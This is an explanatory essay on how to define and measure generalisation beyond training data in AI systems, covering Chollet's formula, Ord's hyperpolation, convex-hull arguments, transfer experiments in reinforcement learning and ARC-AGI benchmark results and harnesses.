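Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much new skill a system gains for the knowledge and experience it is given. In simplified form, a task's contribution to the total is:

value of the task × skill required × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The full formula averages this over all tasks in a stated range and over the courses of training the system might go through. Training that doesn't bring the system up to the required skill adds nothing.

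The last three quantities use Kolmogorov complexity, the measure of program length in Legg and Hutter's formula. Each is a proportion of the length of what Chollet calls the solution, the shortest program that does the task well enough.

- Priors are the share of the solution that the system already contains before it trains on the task.
- Experience is the relevant information that the system receives in training and did not already have. If a slow learner needs the same lesson ten times, all ten count.
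- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution still missing when one has both the starting system and the shortest program that gets everything right in training.

An example from Chollet shows how a program can fit its training data perfectly and still fail on new data. A learner sees that −0.75 has the label "false" and 0.15 has the label "true". A program that checks whether a number is above zero labels both correctly, but it mislabels −0.1, which should be "true". A longer program that stores the two examples and copies the label of the nearest one would label −0.1 correctly, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15 than to −0.75.

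Suppose a task's solution is 1,000 bits long. A system that starts with 200 of them has priors of 0.2. If it takes in the other 800 without repetition, its experience is 0.8. With a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, the last part of the formula comes to 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5. A slower learner might need enough repetition to raise its experience to 1.8, and would get 0.25. A third system, whose developers built in 950 of the bits, has priors of 0.95. Its generalisation difficulty can't be higher than 0.05, because only 5% of the solution was missing. With an experience of 0.05, it gets at most 0.05. All three systems end up with the same skill. Chollet objects to ordinary benchmarks because developers can raise a system's skill with built-in knowledge or unlimited practice, and a skill score does not show that they have done so.

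Having read so much does not necessarily give a language model a low score on this measure, because priors only include information that is relevant to the task. Having read a worked solution lowers its score much more than having read a million irrelevant pages, which has almost no effect.

Comparing machines with people also requires knowing how much knowledge people are born with. Chollet relies on a theory from developmental psychology that infants start with basic assumptions about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and geometry. He recommends tests that require no other prior knowledge, so that neither people nor machines have an advantage. This is a sensible way to design a test, although psychologists have not settled which assumptions are innate.

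Like Legg and Hutter's measure, the formula can't be calculated exactly, and the evaluator still has to choose the range of tasks and the value of each. Chollet restricts the range to tasks that matter to humans, arguing that this is the only scope people can sensibly assess. The formula is mainly useful as a list of what an evaluator has to control or report.

### Between, past and off the data

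Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, uses geometry to describe novelty. If weather stations stand in a row along a straight road, estimating the temperature between two stations is interpolation, and estimating it on the road beyond the last station is extrapolation. Ord uses a third term, hyperpolation, for estimating it in a field to the north, because there are no measurements from anywhere off the road.

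His general definitions work in any number of dimensions. Interpolation applies to points inside the convex hull of the data, the shape that a tight wrapping around the data points would enclose. Extrapolation applies to points outside the hull but still on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space that the data points span. Hyperpolation applies to points outside that flat space.

Hyperpolation can be more than guesswork, because a curve can contain good clues about the surface it belongs to. Suppose someone measures heights along the line y = 1, finds that they follow the hyperbola √(x² + 1), and wants to predict the height at x = 3, y = 4, away from that line. If y made no difference, the answer would be √10, or about 3.2. But the 1 in the formula could be y², in which case the height at any point would be √(x² + y²), its distance from the origin. The surface would then be a cone,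 the measured curve a slice through it, and the answer 5. Ord gives the everyday example of a lamp near a wall, where a person can use the curved edge of the light on the wall to work out the cone of light that fills the room.

Ord prefers the cone because the whole surface is simpler than the slice. This is a good reason but not a proof, since infinitely many surfaces contain the same curve. One of them is an identical cone with its tip at y = 2, which gives a height of about 3.6 at the same point. Interpolation and extrapolation also depend on assumptions of this kind, but hyperpolation has no data off the line, which would quickly expose a wrong guess.

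In 2024, Ord suggested that AI systems lacked fundamental creativity because they were bad at hyperpolation. He took the apparent absence of new results in mathematics or science from such models as one sign of this. New mathematical results from AI in 2026 have removed that evidence, although a new proof could still be close to older proofs. The essay *Why Can't AI Tell Jokes?* argues similarly that language models can hyperpolate a little in humour but do it badly. However, jokes and theorems don't come with coordinates, so it is hard to check whether a particular one is off the space of earlier examples or somewhere between them. Without such a check, people may call anything AI does badly "hyperpolation".

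Whether an output counts as hyperpolation depends on which data it is compared with, as Ord's example of video shows. Some systems take a single photograph and generate the next few seconds of film. Relative to the photograph this is hyperpolation, because the photograph shows a single instant and the system has to predict later ones. But developers trained these systems on a great many films, and Ord presumes that the systems learned to do this mostly by interpolating and extrapolating from those films.

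### Nearly every photograph is extrapolation

A black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in a 784-dimensional space, with one dimension for the brightness of each pixel. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) define interpolation, as Ord does, as falling within the convex hull of the training data. They argue that this almost never happens in spaces of more than about 100 dimensions.

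A new example can be inside the hull only if it falls within the range of the training examples on every measurement. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, each with 1,000 independent measurements. On any one measurement, the new example has a 2 in 1,001 chance of being the highest or lowest. But the chance that it stays within the range on all 1,000 measurements is only about 14%, and even then it may be outside the hull.

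Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball with d dimensions. As d grows, a new point is almost certain to be inside the convex hull of the training points if there are more than 2^(d/2) ÷ d of them, and almost certain to be outside if there are fewer. With 100 dimensions, this threshold is about 11 trillion points.

They found the same pattern in real pictures. They took a trained image network's internal description of each picture, a list of 512 numbers, and kept only a few. With 10 numbers, between 90% and 95% of the test pictures were inside the hull of the training pictures. With 30, the figure was 14% for handwritten digits and at most 1% for two collections of photographs. Networks classify such test pictures very well, so being outside the hull is a poor predictor of failure.

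This is a strong objection to the claim that neural networks only interpolate, at least in the geometrical sense of the word. It does not support boasts that they extrapolate, because by this definition even a crude program extrapolates whenever it labels a new photograph. *How Large Language Models (LLMs) Extrapolate* (2025) notes that if everything is extrapolation, extrapolation can seem banal. Freeborn thinks that arguments over these terms are often really about whether the systems understand anything, and that a lack of shared definitions has confused the debate.

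Ord's definition of hyperpolation has the reverse problem, because it can leave nothing that counts as hyperpolation. In a space of d dimensions, d + 1 points are enough to span the whole space unless they all lie in a lower-dimensional subspace. ImageNet, one of the collections of photographs, has 150,528 dimensions and about a million training pictures. If those pictures span the space, no possible picture is outside it. Another photograph of a dog and a screen of random static would then both be extrapolation, although only the static is unusual.

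Ord allows for a curved version of his definition. Natural images may occupy only a thin, curved part of the space of possible images, much as nearly all mobile phones are on the surface of the Earth. Hyperpolation would then mean moving off that surface, where images of static lie. The curvature doesn't make new images more likely to count as interpolation, because Balestriero and colleagues found that whether they fall within the hull of the training data depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the data. The curved version does give a more useful idea of novelty, but applying it requires first working out where the surface is.

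### Training sets that outsiders cannot inspect

The developers of leading models often keep their training data secret. Voigt and colleagues argue that outsiders therefore can't tell how far any test problem is from what a model has seen. They cite earlier research that found serious overlaps between training data and two popular programming benchmarks. Some newer benchmarks use only problems published after a model's training ended. This makes exact copies unlikely, but a newly published problem may still be an old one with different story details.

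Voigt and colleagues avoided the problem by working with a fully known set of millions of short arithmetic programs, each with at most six operations such as addition or taking a sine. They trained models to write the right program given 1,000 input-output pairs. They measured the distance between programs in two ways, by their structure and by the shapes of their graphs. These measures can differ. For example, the programs x + x and 2 × x have the same graph but different structures.

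In one experiment, the models trained on programs from the 80% nearest the centre of the space and were then tested on programs from the outer 20%. Performance fell by over 30% when the models had to write programs with unfamiliar structures. In another, training examples that varied in both structure and behaviour raised the success rate on shifted tests from about 10% to about 19%. These models learned only a toy language, so the percentages don't indicate how GPT-6 Astra would perform. The experiments are valuable because "unfamiliar" had a definite meaning, which is rare in tests of commercial models.

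### New tasks made of old parts

Many tasks are new only in that they combine familiar ones. For example, a system that has learned to search Google and to save a list to a file might be asked to search Google and save the results to a file. *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence* (Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to illustrate a number called domain distance.

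They write the solution to every task as a diagram of steps with arrows between them. To compare two diagrams, they find the largest part that both have in common and score how well its steps match, from 0 to 1. The difference between the diagrams is:

Δ = 1 − (sum of the matching scores)² ÷ (steps in one diagram × steps in the other)

The difference between two diagrams ranges from 0, if they are identical, to 1, if they have nothing in common. The domain distance of a new task is its difference from the most similar task in training.

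Suppose searching takes two steps, saving takes two steps, and the combined task takes all four. The search diagram matches two of the four steps perfectly, so Δ = 1 − 2² ÷ (4 × 2) = 0.5. Saving gives the same result, so the domain distance of the combined task is 0.5. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues treat distances from 0.4 to 0.7 as the middle range, where a system must combine programs it has seen. Below about 0.15, the system only has to fill in new details. Above about 0.85, it faces a highly dissimilar task, such as learning to drive after training only on web pages.

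But the system already knows all four steps, and only the link between the two halves is new. Domain distance does not capture this because it compares the new task with one old task at a time. A measure that compared the task with everything the system knows would put it much closer. Chollet's generalisation difficulty is such a measure, and it would be low here because a very short program could join two solutions that the starting system already contains. Both answers are valid, since domain distance measures how unusual the request is and generalisation difficulty measures how much the system has to invent.

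Domain distance also depends on what counts as one step. In this system a single step can contain a program of any complexity, so adding a step called "drive the car" would make the diagram for driving very short. The published tests were modest, with an average distance of 0.09 between training and test tasks. The models tested were versions of GPT-2 and a similar model, which had already been trained on a great deal of text that the calculation treated as negligible.

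### Choosing a measure of distance

The meaning of "beyond the training data" depends on how one measures distance from that data, and reasonable measures can disagree even in simple cases. *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) describes networks trained only on the inputs 0 and 1. An input of 0.5 counts as interpolation under the convex hull definition, because it lies between the two. The paper counts it as extrapolation, because it had no chance of appearing in training. The paper's definition matched the networks' behaviour better here, since they gave widely differing answers between 0 and 1 until the researchers added a little random noise to the training inputs.

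The zero-chance definition has exceptions too. If a network is designed to treat an object the same way wherever it appears in a picture, moving the object to a new place creates an input the network has never seen but can handle predictably. A good measure therefore has to ignore differences that don't matter to the system.

The main options compare different things and need different information:

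| Measure | What it compares | What the evaluator needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | One new input with the training inputs | The training inputs as coordinates | Almost everything is outside in high dimensions |
| Chance of appearing in training | One new input with the training distribution | The distribution itself | Counts harmless changes as new |
| Divergence d | Two collections of inputs | Samples of both and a set of possible rules | Does not detect a changed rule |
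| Wasserstein distance | Two collections of inputs, by how far one must move to become the other | Samples of both and a distance between single inputs | Does not detect a changed rule |
| Structural or behavioural distance | Two programs | The programs, or their outputs | The two versions can disagree |
| Domain distance | A new task's solution with the nearest training task's | Solutions written as diagrams of steps | Misses combinations of known parts |
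| Generalisation difficulty | A task's solution with the starting system and what sufficed in training | The shortest programs | Nobody can compute it exactly |

If a model's training set is secret, outsiders can't calculate any of these distances directly. They can write new tasks and keep them private, which is good evidence that the model hasn't seen those exact tasks, but the distance remains unknown. Developers have the data, so they could publish scores at several distances and show how quickly performance falls as tasks become less familiar. Readers need the distance to interpret a score, since System B's 70% on new tasks would be far more impressive at a domain distance of 0.9 than at 0.1.

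## Does training on many tasks produce wide generalisation?

In *AGI safety from first principles*, Richard Ngo (2020) distinguishes two approaches to building AI, which roughly correspond to breadth and strong generalisation. In the task-based approach, developers optimise an agent for each task. In the generalisation-based approach, an agent can understand new tasks with little or no training on them, because it reuses what it learned elsewhere.

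Ngo compares the task-based approach to electricity, a general technology that engineers still had to adapt to each use. His main examples are the game-playing agents of the time, which were trained by reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a system attempts a task and receives a score, and the training software adjusts the system's weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. RL had produced superb players of Go, StarCraft and Dota, but each needed an enormous amount of practice at its one game. Ngo's first example of the generalisation-based approach is OpenAI's GPT-2, which learned to predict the next word and then set records on other language tasks without being trained specifically for them. People are his other example, because their jobs differ from almost everything they evolved to do or learned as children.

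He sees the two approaches as ends of a spectrum, because how we divide activities into tasks is fairly arbitrary. DeepMind's AlphaZero trained by playing against itself and then faced humans, who play in a different style. One could call that a single task, or two tasks with some generalisation between them.

Ngo expected task-based training to work well wherever data is plentiful, including for self-driving cars and most of the work in medicine, law and mathematics. He thought it would work poorly for running a company, because there are few chief executives to learn from and a simulation would have to include markets, rivals and governments. He expected developers to succeed sooner by training agents on different tasks with plenty of data, such as following instructions in a simulated world, and relying on the agents to apply their ability to plan and learn to running a company. This only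 works if practice on many tasks produces skills that carry over to new ones.

### The argument from breadth

The reasons for expecting it to work form a short argument:

1. Training data can be so large and varied that a network cannot memorise it all.
2. A network that cannot store every answer has to compress the data, and compression favours whatever structure the examples share.
3. The shared structure also applies to tasks outside the training data.

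For example, a table of the sums of every ordered pair of whole numbers below a million would need a trillion entries. The method children learn at school needs only the 100 sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying. A network too small to hold the table could still get every sum right by finding this method, which would also work on seven-digit numbers outside the table.

The essay *Scaling Hypothesis* suggests that a neural network behaves like a collection of many smaller networks. With little data, these learn superficial patterns or memorise examples, but hard and varied problems can force them into real learning. The essay adds that a network trained on many tasks starts the next one with good assumptions, and so needs fewer examples of it. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo disputed Eliezer Yudkowsky's description of GPT-3 as a shallow memoriser of patterns, arguing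 that memorising more and more patterns eventually requires understanding them abstractly. He told Filan in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* that a system can get by on memorised rules of thumb in a narrow domain, but a wide range of environments requires it to "get more out of less".

### How much a network can memorise

The claim about memory is less secure than it sounds, because a large training set does not by itself prevent memorisation, as the experiment with random labels showed. *Just Ask for Generalization* (2021) argues that diverse data does more for generalisation than clever model design, but it also calls deep networks "data sponges" that can quickly memorise vast amounts of data.

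For a language model, though, a comparison of sizes supports the claim. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. Ten trillion words of text, at six bytes each, take up 60 terabytes, or 300 times as much. The model could memorise many famous passages but not all of the text.

### One method or thousands

A network without room to memorise every answer could still learn a separate method for each type of task, rather than a single general one. Ten thousand such methods would take up far less space than the answers. The network would then handle new examples of the types it was trained on but fail on a new type. Compression favours merging two methods only when they share enough for the merger to save space.

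Agüera y Arcas thinks language has this common structure. He told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. The term recalls computer science, where a problem is complete for a class if a method that solves it can be adapted to every other problem in the class. A model needs to add to predict what follows "48,213 + 7,908 =", and it needs to know some law to predict the end of a legal judgment. In *What is Intelligence?* (2025), Agüera y Arcas tentatively dates the unexpected arrival of real AI to 2021, with Google's LaMDA.

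Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described an early sign of wide generalisation to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei* (2026). He said that around the time of GPT-2 he saw a model continue a list of house sizes and prices. It was doing a crude version of linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, although it had never seen that exact list. Nobody set out to teach the model this skill, but the web is full of tables, so it is hard to say how new the task was.

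"AGI-complete" is also only an analogy, because there is no proof that a method for predicting text can be adapted to every other cognitive task. A perfect predictor would have to add correctly, but training only rewards good predictions on average. A kind of problem that makes up a millionth of the text has almost no effect on that average, so a model can predict text very well and still be very bad at that kind of problem. In humans, other cognitive abilities do not all depend on language. Musser notes that people who lose the ability to speak or understand words through brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models are different because their linguistic and reasoning abilities are not cleanly separated. If so, the human evidence neither weakens nor supports his position.

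### From varied text to varied environments

A reinforcement learning (RL) environment is a setting where a model can practise and be scored, such as a collection of programming problems with automatic tests. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) predict that training on thousands of varied environments will help agents generalise to new tasks, as training on varied text did for language models. Before GPT-3, developers got the best results by training a model further on each language task. GPT-3 often did better than those specialised models after seeing a few examples in its prompt. Barnett and colleagues thought that RL in mid-2025 was still at the earlier stage, because models' skills broke down outside the situations they had practised.

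Barnett and colleagues also estimated how much practice this would take. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years of non-stop work at five minutes each. The RL stage took about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Leading developers use roughly 1,000 times as many for pretraining, the initial training on text, so an RL stage of that size would need about 6,000 years' worth of tasks. Barnett and colleagues treat this as roughly 10,000 years, given the uncertainty.

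However, the estimate only indicates how much practice a pretraining-sized budget would allow, not how much would produce generalisation. Memory is also a weaker constraint in RL than in pretraining. The final answers to 600,000 mathematics problems would take up a few megabytes, which a large model could easily store.

Barnett and colleagues propose getting enough tasks by having models copy existing software. The model receives a detailed specification, and the program it writes passes if it behaves exactly like the original. They expect this to teach models to follow instructions precisely and recover from mistakes over long projects. They doubt this would lead to fully automating labour, since a model could be an excellent programmer without being a competent manager. All three work at Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments, so they have a commercial interest in the prediction.

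Amodei made a similar argument to Patel from the history of language models. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow range of literary text and did not generalise well to other kinds of text. Generalisation began with GPT-2, which was trained on a broad sample of the web. He thinks RL is following the same path, from mathematics competitions to code and then to many other tasks.

Developers could train on a web that already existed, but they have to choose their RL environments, and they may choose ones that resemble the tests they want their models to pass. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now leads Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* (2025) that he suspects this happens inadvertently. He said that this, together with poor generalisation, could explain why models did so well on hard tests but could introduce a second bug while fixing a first, then bring back the first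 when asked to fix the second.

Sutskever imagined two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first student, but with even more practice, because developers collect every available competition problem and then generate more.

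This is also Goertzel's complaint about systems trained on every job. Developers who find a gap can add training for it, and the model's score will rise whether or not the model handles the next gap any better. Patel put a version of this objection to Amodei, attributing it loosely to the RL pioneer Richard Sutton. The objection was that a system with a human-like ability to learn should not need purpose-built environments to learn Excel, PowerPoint or a web browser. Amodei answered that Anthropic builds environments to collect enough variety for the model to generalise, not to cover every skill. That is a reasonable aim, but an outsider cannot tell from a list of environments whether Anthropic has achieved it.

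### Learning from less

People also learn from far less data. Amodei acknowledges that language models train on trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and that no human sees that many. Someone who read or heard 30,000 words a day would need more than 90,000 years to reach a trillion. This training therefore falls far short of Bach's standard for intelligence, which is learning better than people from far less reading. Sutskever told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He also said that a fifteen-year-old knows much less than a model but knows it more deeply, and does not make the same mistakes.

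Amodei thinks the comparison between language models and children leaves out evolution. A language model starts with random weights, while a baby's brain already has a lot of structure. He places pretraining somewhere between human evolution and human learning, so it should need more data than a child does.

Sutskever accepts part of this explanation. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but only with a visual system that evolved over a very long time. He remembers being able to recognise cars well enough for driving when he was five. But he does not think evolution can explain why people learn mathematics and programming so well, since these skills are too recent. He concludes that people may have a better way of learning.

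His examples make it unlikely that people inherit specific knowledge of programming, but they don't rule out an inherited talent for abstraction that evolved for other reasons and turned out to be useful for programming. Evolution would then be a case of training on one range of tasks that produced skills for another, as Ngo suggests. This would support the idea that breadth can lead to generalisation, but it would leave unclear whether current training methods can do the same.

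A system that learns slowly in training may still learn quickly afterwards. Amodei said that trained models are very good at learning from material within a single input of up to about a million tokens. Patel asked why, in that case, companies still build environments to teach models to use particular applications. Measuring how many examples a model needs for each new kind of task could settle the matter. If training on many kinds of task improves a model's ability to learn, the number should fall as more kinds are added. If the thousandth kind takes as many examples as the tenth, training has made the model broader but no quicker to learn.

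### Training on some tasks and testing on others

Researchers can test for transfer by controlling what a model practises. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, did this with 40 programs that generate mathematics problems, from arithmetic to logic puzzles. Each program produces problems that call for one type of strategy. Sun and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, RL training on 1,000 problems at a time and then tested it on three kinds of new problem:

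| Kind of generalisation | Example of a training problem | Example of a test problem |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory: a harder version of the same problem | Count the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of an octagon | Do the same for a twelve-sided figure |
| Compositional: a combination of two practised skills | Find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers; separately, find the roots of a polynomial | Find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials |
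| Transformative: a problem that needs a different strategy | Count the five-letter words that can be made from three Cs, two As and two Ts | Count the words of length n that can be made from n − 1 each of A, B and C |

Exploratory generalisation was often good but varied widely. On logic puzzles, the model started at 30%, and training added 61 percentage points at the practised difficulty and 53 at a harder level. In geometry, the corresponding gains were 31 and 8 points. Training on the two easiest levels of greatest-common-divisor problems raised accuracy on the third level from 6% to 10%. Accuracy on the fifth level stayed at 3%, even when training covered the first four.

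Compositional generalisation was much weaker. Training raised accuracy on rotating figures inside polygons by nearly 70 percentage points, from 13%. But when a problem required two practised skills together, most gains were around 6 points or less, and accuracy did not improve on problems that combined common divisors with polynomial roots. The two best pairs gained 7.5 and 15 points. Replacing either skill in those pairs with a similar one substantially reduced the gain, which suggests that transfer depended on a close fit between the skills.

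The word-counting problem in the table illustrates why transformative generalisation is hard. The practised method is to work through the cases one by one, according to how often C appears, which becomes very long as n grows. It is quicker to count all 3ⁿ possible words and subtract the three that use a single letter throughout, since only those use a letter too many times. The answer is 3ⁿ − 3, or 240 when n is 5.

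After training, the model's accuracy on problems that needed a new strategy was often still 0%. In one setting it rose by 10 percentage points, but only because the old method worked on the easier versions. On problems about the rank of a matrix, a measure of how many of its rows are independent, training raised accuracy by 56 points on the familiar kind but lowered it from 70% to about 40% on the kind that needed a new strategy.

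These results support the claim that shared structure transfers when the new problem is a moderately harder version of an old one. They also give reason to doubt that narrow practice produces new combinations or strategies. They do not test whether breadth helps, because Sun and colleagues kept the training narrow to make the source of any improvement easier to identify. Sun and colleagues suggest that models may need to see diverse strategies earlier in training to find new ones, which is close to what Amodei and Barnett expect. They also warn that developers could patch many of these failures with targeted data and so hide a deeper weakness.

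Agents show a similar pattern outside mathematics. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that training in one environment usually helped in others, but by less than in the original. Training in WebShop, a simulated online shop, consistently helped elsewhere, but training in BabyAI, a simple grid world, lowered the scores of 7-billion-weight models in other environments by an average of 3.23 points. Their WebShop score fell from 28.59 to 10.25. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) also found that RL often lowered success in unfamiliar domains. In one comparison, agents kept their other abilities best after training on simulated science experiments, closely followed by Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Planning-related features of the environments explained the differences better than the other features examined, so the choice of tasks seems to matter as well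 as their number.

Testing whether breadth itself improves generalisation requires varying the number of kinds of task. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared training on 25,000 real programming-contest problems with training on 20,000 artificial problems from four environments. The model was another small one, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The varied training led to better results on two mathematics benchmarks, although it used fewer problems and none came from those benchmarks. This is direct evidence that breadth produces transfer, but it is not conclusive, because the two sets also differed in whether the problems were real or artificial, and programming and mathematics both depend on exact, step-by-step reasoning.

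*Divergent Paths* (2026) describes a model trained to tell successful runs by AI agents from failed ones. Training on more agents helped it judge runs by new agents, but training on more benchmarks did not help it judge runs on new benchmarks. The model's score is the chance that it will rate a random successful run above a random failed one, so guessing would score 50%. On runs by an agent it had not seen, it averaged 79.5% after training on runs by one other agent and 83.5% after training on runs by two. The tasks were the same in both cases, so the improvement came from the variety of agents. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the model did no better than an untrained version, however many benchmarks it had trained on.

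## What tests on unfamiliar games and puzzles show

The experiments on transfer used small models whose training the researchers could control. Outsiders can't control a leading model's training, so they test it on tasks it is unlikely to have seen. The best-known such tests are the ARC-AGI series, which began with Chollet's ARC puzzles in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that he and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, now runs the series.

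### From puzzles to games

In the original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help, and there are too few examples for ordinary statistical learning. As Chollet recommended, the puzzles rely only on basic ideas about objects and shapes, and the official scores come from puzzles that are kept private. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but harder rules. A typical puzzle takes people about 300 seconds, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1.

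This design worked for about five years. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. The best entry in 2024 reached 53.5%. Language models of every size did badly until OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering. The foundation regards those two as the first systems with some fluid intelligence, the ability to solve problems without having learned how.

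The foundation also thinks developers later got around the design. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the ARC style, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such puzzles, few private ones would be very different from the practice set. The foundation believes this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, "either incidentally or intentionally". Its evidence is the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC files store colours as numbers, and the model correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although its prompt didn't mention ARC or explain the code. The model had almost certainly trained on ARC material, but this doesn't show how much that training raised its score.

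ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 games. Anyone can play 25 of them. The foundation uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models and keeps another 55 fully private for its competition. The games contain no letters, numbers, pictures of real things or conventions such as green for "go". The designers considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

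### Playing without instructions

One of the public games, code-named cd82, appears like the others as a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. A player has at most five action keys, an undo key and the ability to click on a cell. Players get no explanation of what the keys do or how to win, and a model is told in its prompt only that it is playing a game and should try to win.

A player of cd82 can discover by experimenting that one key turns a container and another applies paint. The top-left corner of the screen shows a target picture. The player has to realise that the container's direction determines where the paint goes, turn the container the right way and paint a copy of the target. In all the games, later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

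ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two leading models failed at the game cd82 in the spring. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one key turned the container, and had detected the paint by its sixth. It never connected the two facts, and scored 0%. GPT-5.5 misidentified cd82 as a game about falling sand or as Flood-It, a colour-filling puzzle.

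The score for each level depends on how many actions the AI takes:

level score = (human baseline ÷ the AI's actions)², up to a maximum of 115%

The foundation had ten members of the public try each game for the first time. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions used by those who completed it. If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 scores 25% on that level and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. A system that completes only the first three levels therefore scores 40% if it matches the human baseline, and 10% if it takes twice as many actions.

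The score does not count thinking between moves. In terms of Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency, it accounts for a system's experience in the game but does not account for the knowledge the system started with.

The foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, which means that at least two of the ten testers finished each one. But in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI used the official logs to estimate that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

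### From under 1% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models, at 0.50%, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. Of their successors, Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% and GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%.

ARC Prize examined 160 runs by these two successors. Most often, a model identified what a key did but failed to work out the wider rule, as Opus did in cd82. The models also repeatedly mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris, Frogger and Breakout, and wasted moves on rules that did not apply. Sometimes they won a level without understanding it. Opus completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to match and push shapes, and it never recovered. These mistakes fit Marcus's description of broad, shallow intelligence, because the models relied on the closest familiar pattern.

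GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July and was the first leading model to finish one of the games in verified testing. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* quotes ARC Prize's finding that the model almost always worked out the main rules but lost because it could not combine them into a long plan. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness (the software around the model during the test). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November with the more favourable harness.

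### Why the harness matters

The harness determines what a model can remember from one move to the next. OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6's low score and found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

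OpenAI then turned on two settings from its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning between moves, and the other, compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI says that no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of one game, but that GPT-5.6 completed all six levels with these settings.

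ARC Prize now tests models with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's memory features, including hidden reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score with the Standard harness was 62.7%, at its highest level of reasoning effort. With the Provider Adapter, it scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none".

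Many reports misleadingly compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.8%. As Constantin (2026) explains in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Astra's score used the Provider Adapter harness, while GPT-5.6's used the Standard harness. With the Standard harness for both, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still an eightfold increase in two months.

ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, which also allows a fair comparison between companies. The argument for the Provider Adapter is that it tests models the way people use them. Chollet accepted this argument in July, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He objected to harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but not to general settings available to every customer.

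An earlier experiment supports this distinction. Researchers at Duke University built a harness while working with three of the public games. With it, Opus 4.6's score on a version of another game, TR87, rose from 0% to 97.1%, but its score on the game BP35 stayed at 0%. The researchers had supplied a strategy that suited some games and not others. Retained reasoning and compaction contain no strategy for any game, so the 99.9% seems a fair measure of what Astra can learn as a product. The 62.7% measures how well it learns when it has to decide what to write down. Brockman overlooks how much depends on what a system's memory holds when he says that it does not matter where the memory is kept.

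The harness can also change which model comes first. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came first with the Standard harness, scoring 81.2% to GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%. Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with the Provider Adapter and 49.8% without it.

### High scores on puzzles and low scores on games

ARC Prize's *Results* lists each model's scores on all three tests but does not label the harness. For several models, other reports make it possible to identify it:

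| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 | Harness for ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | Provider Adapter |
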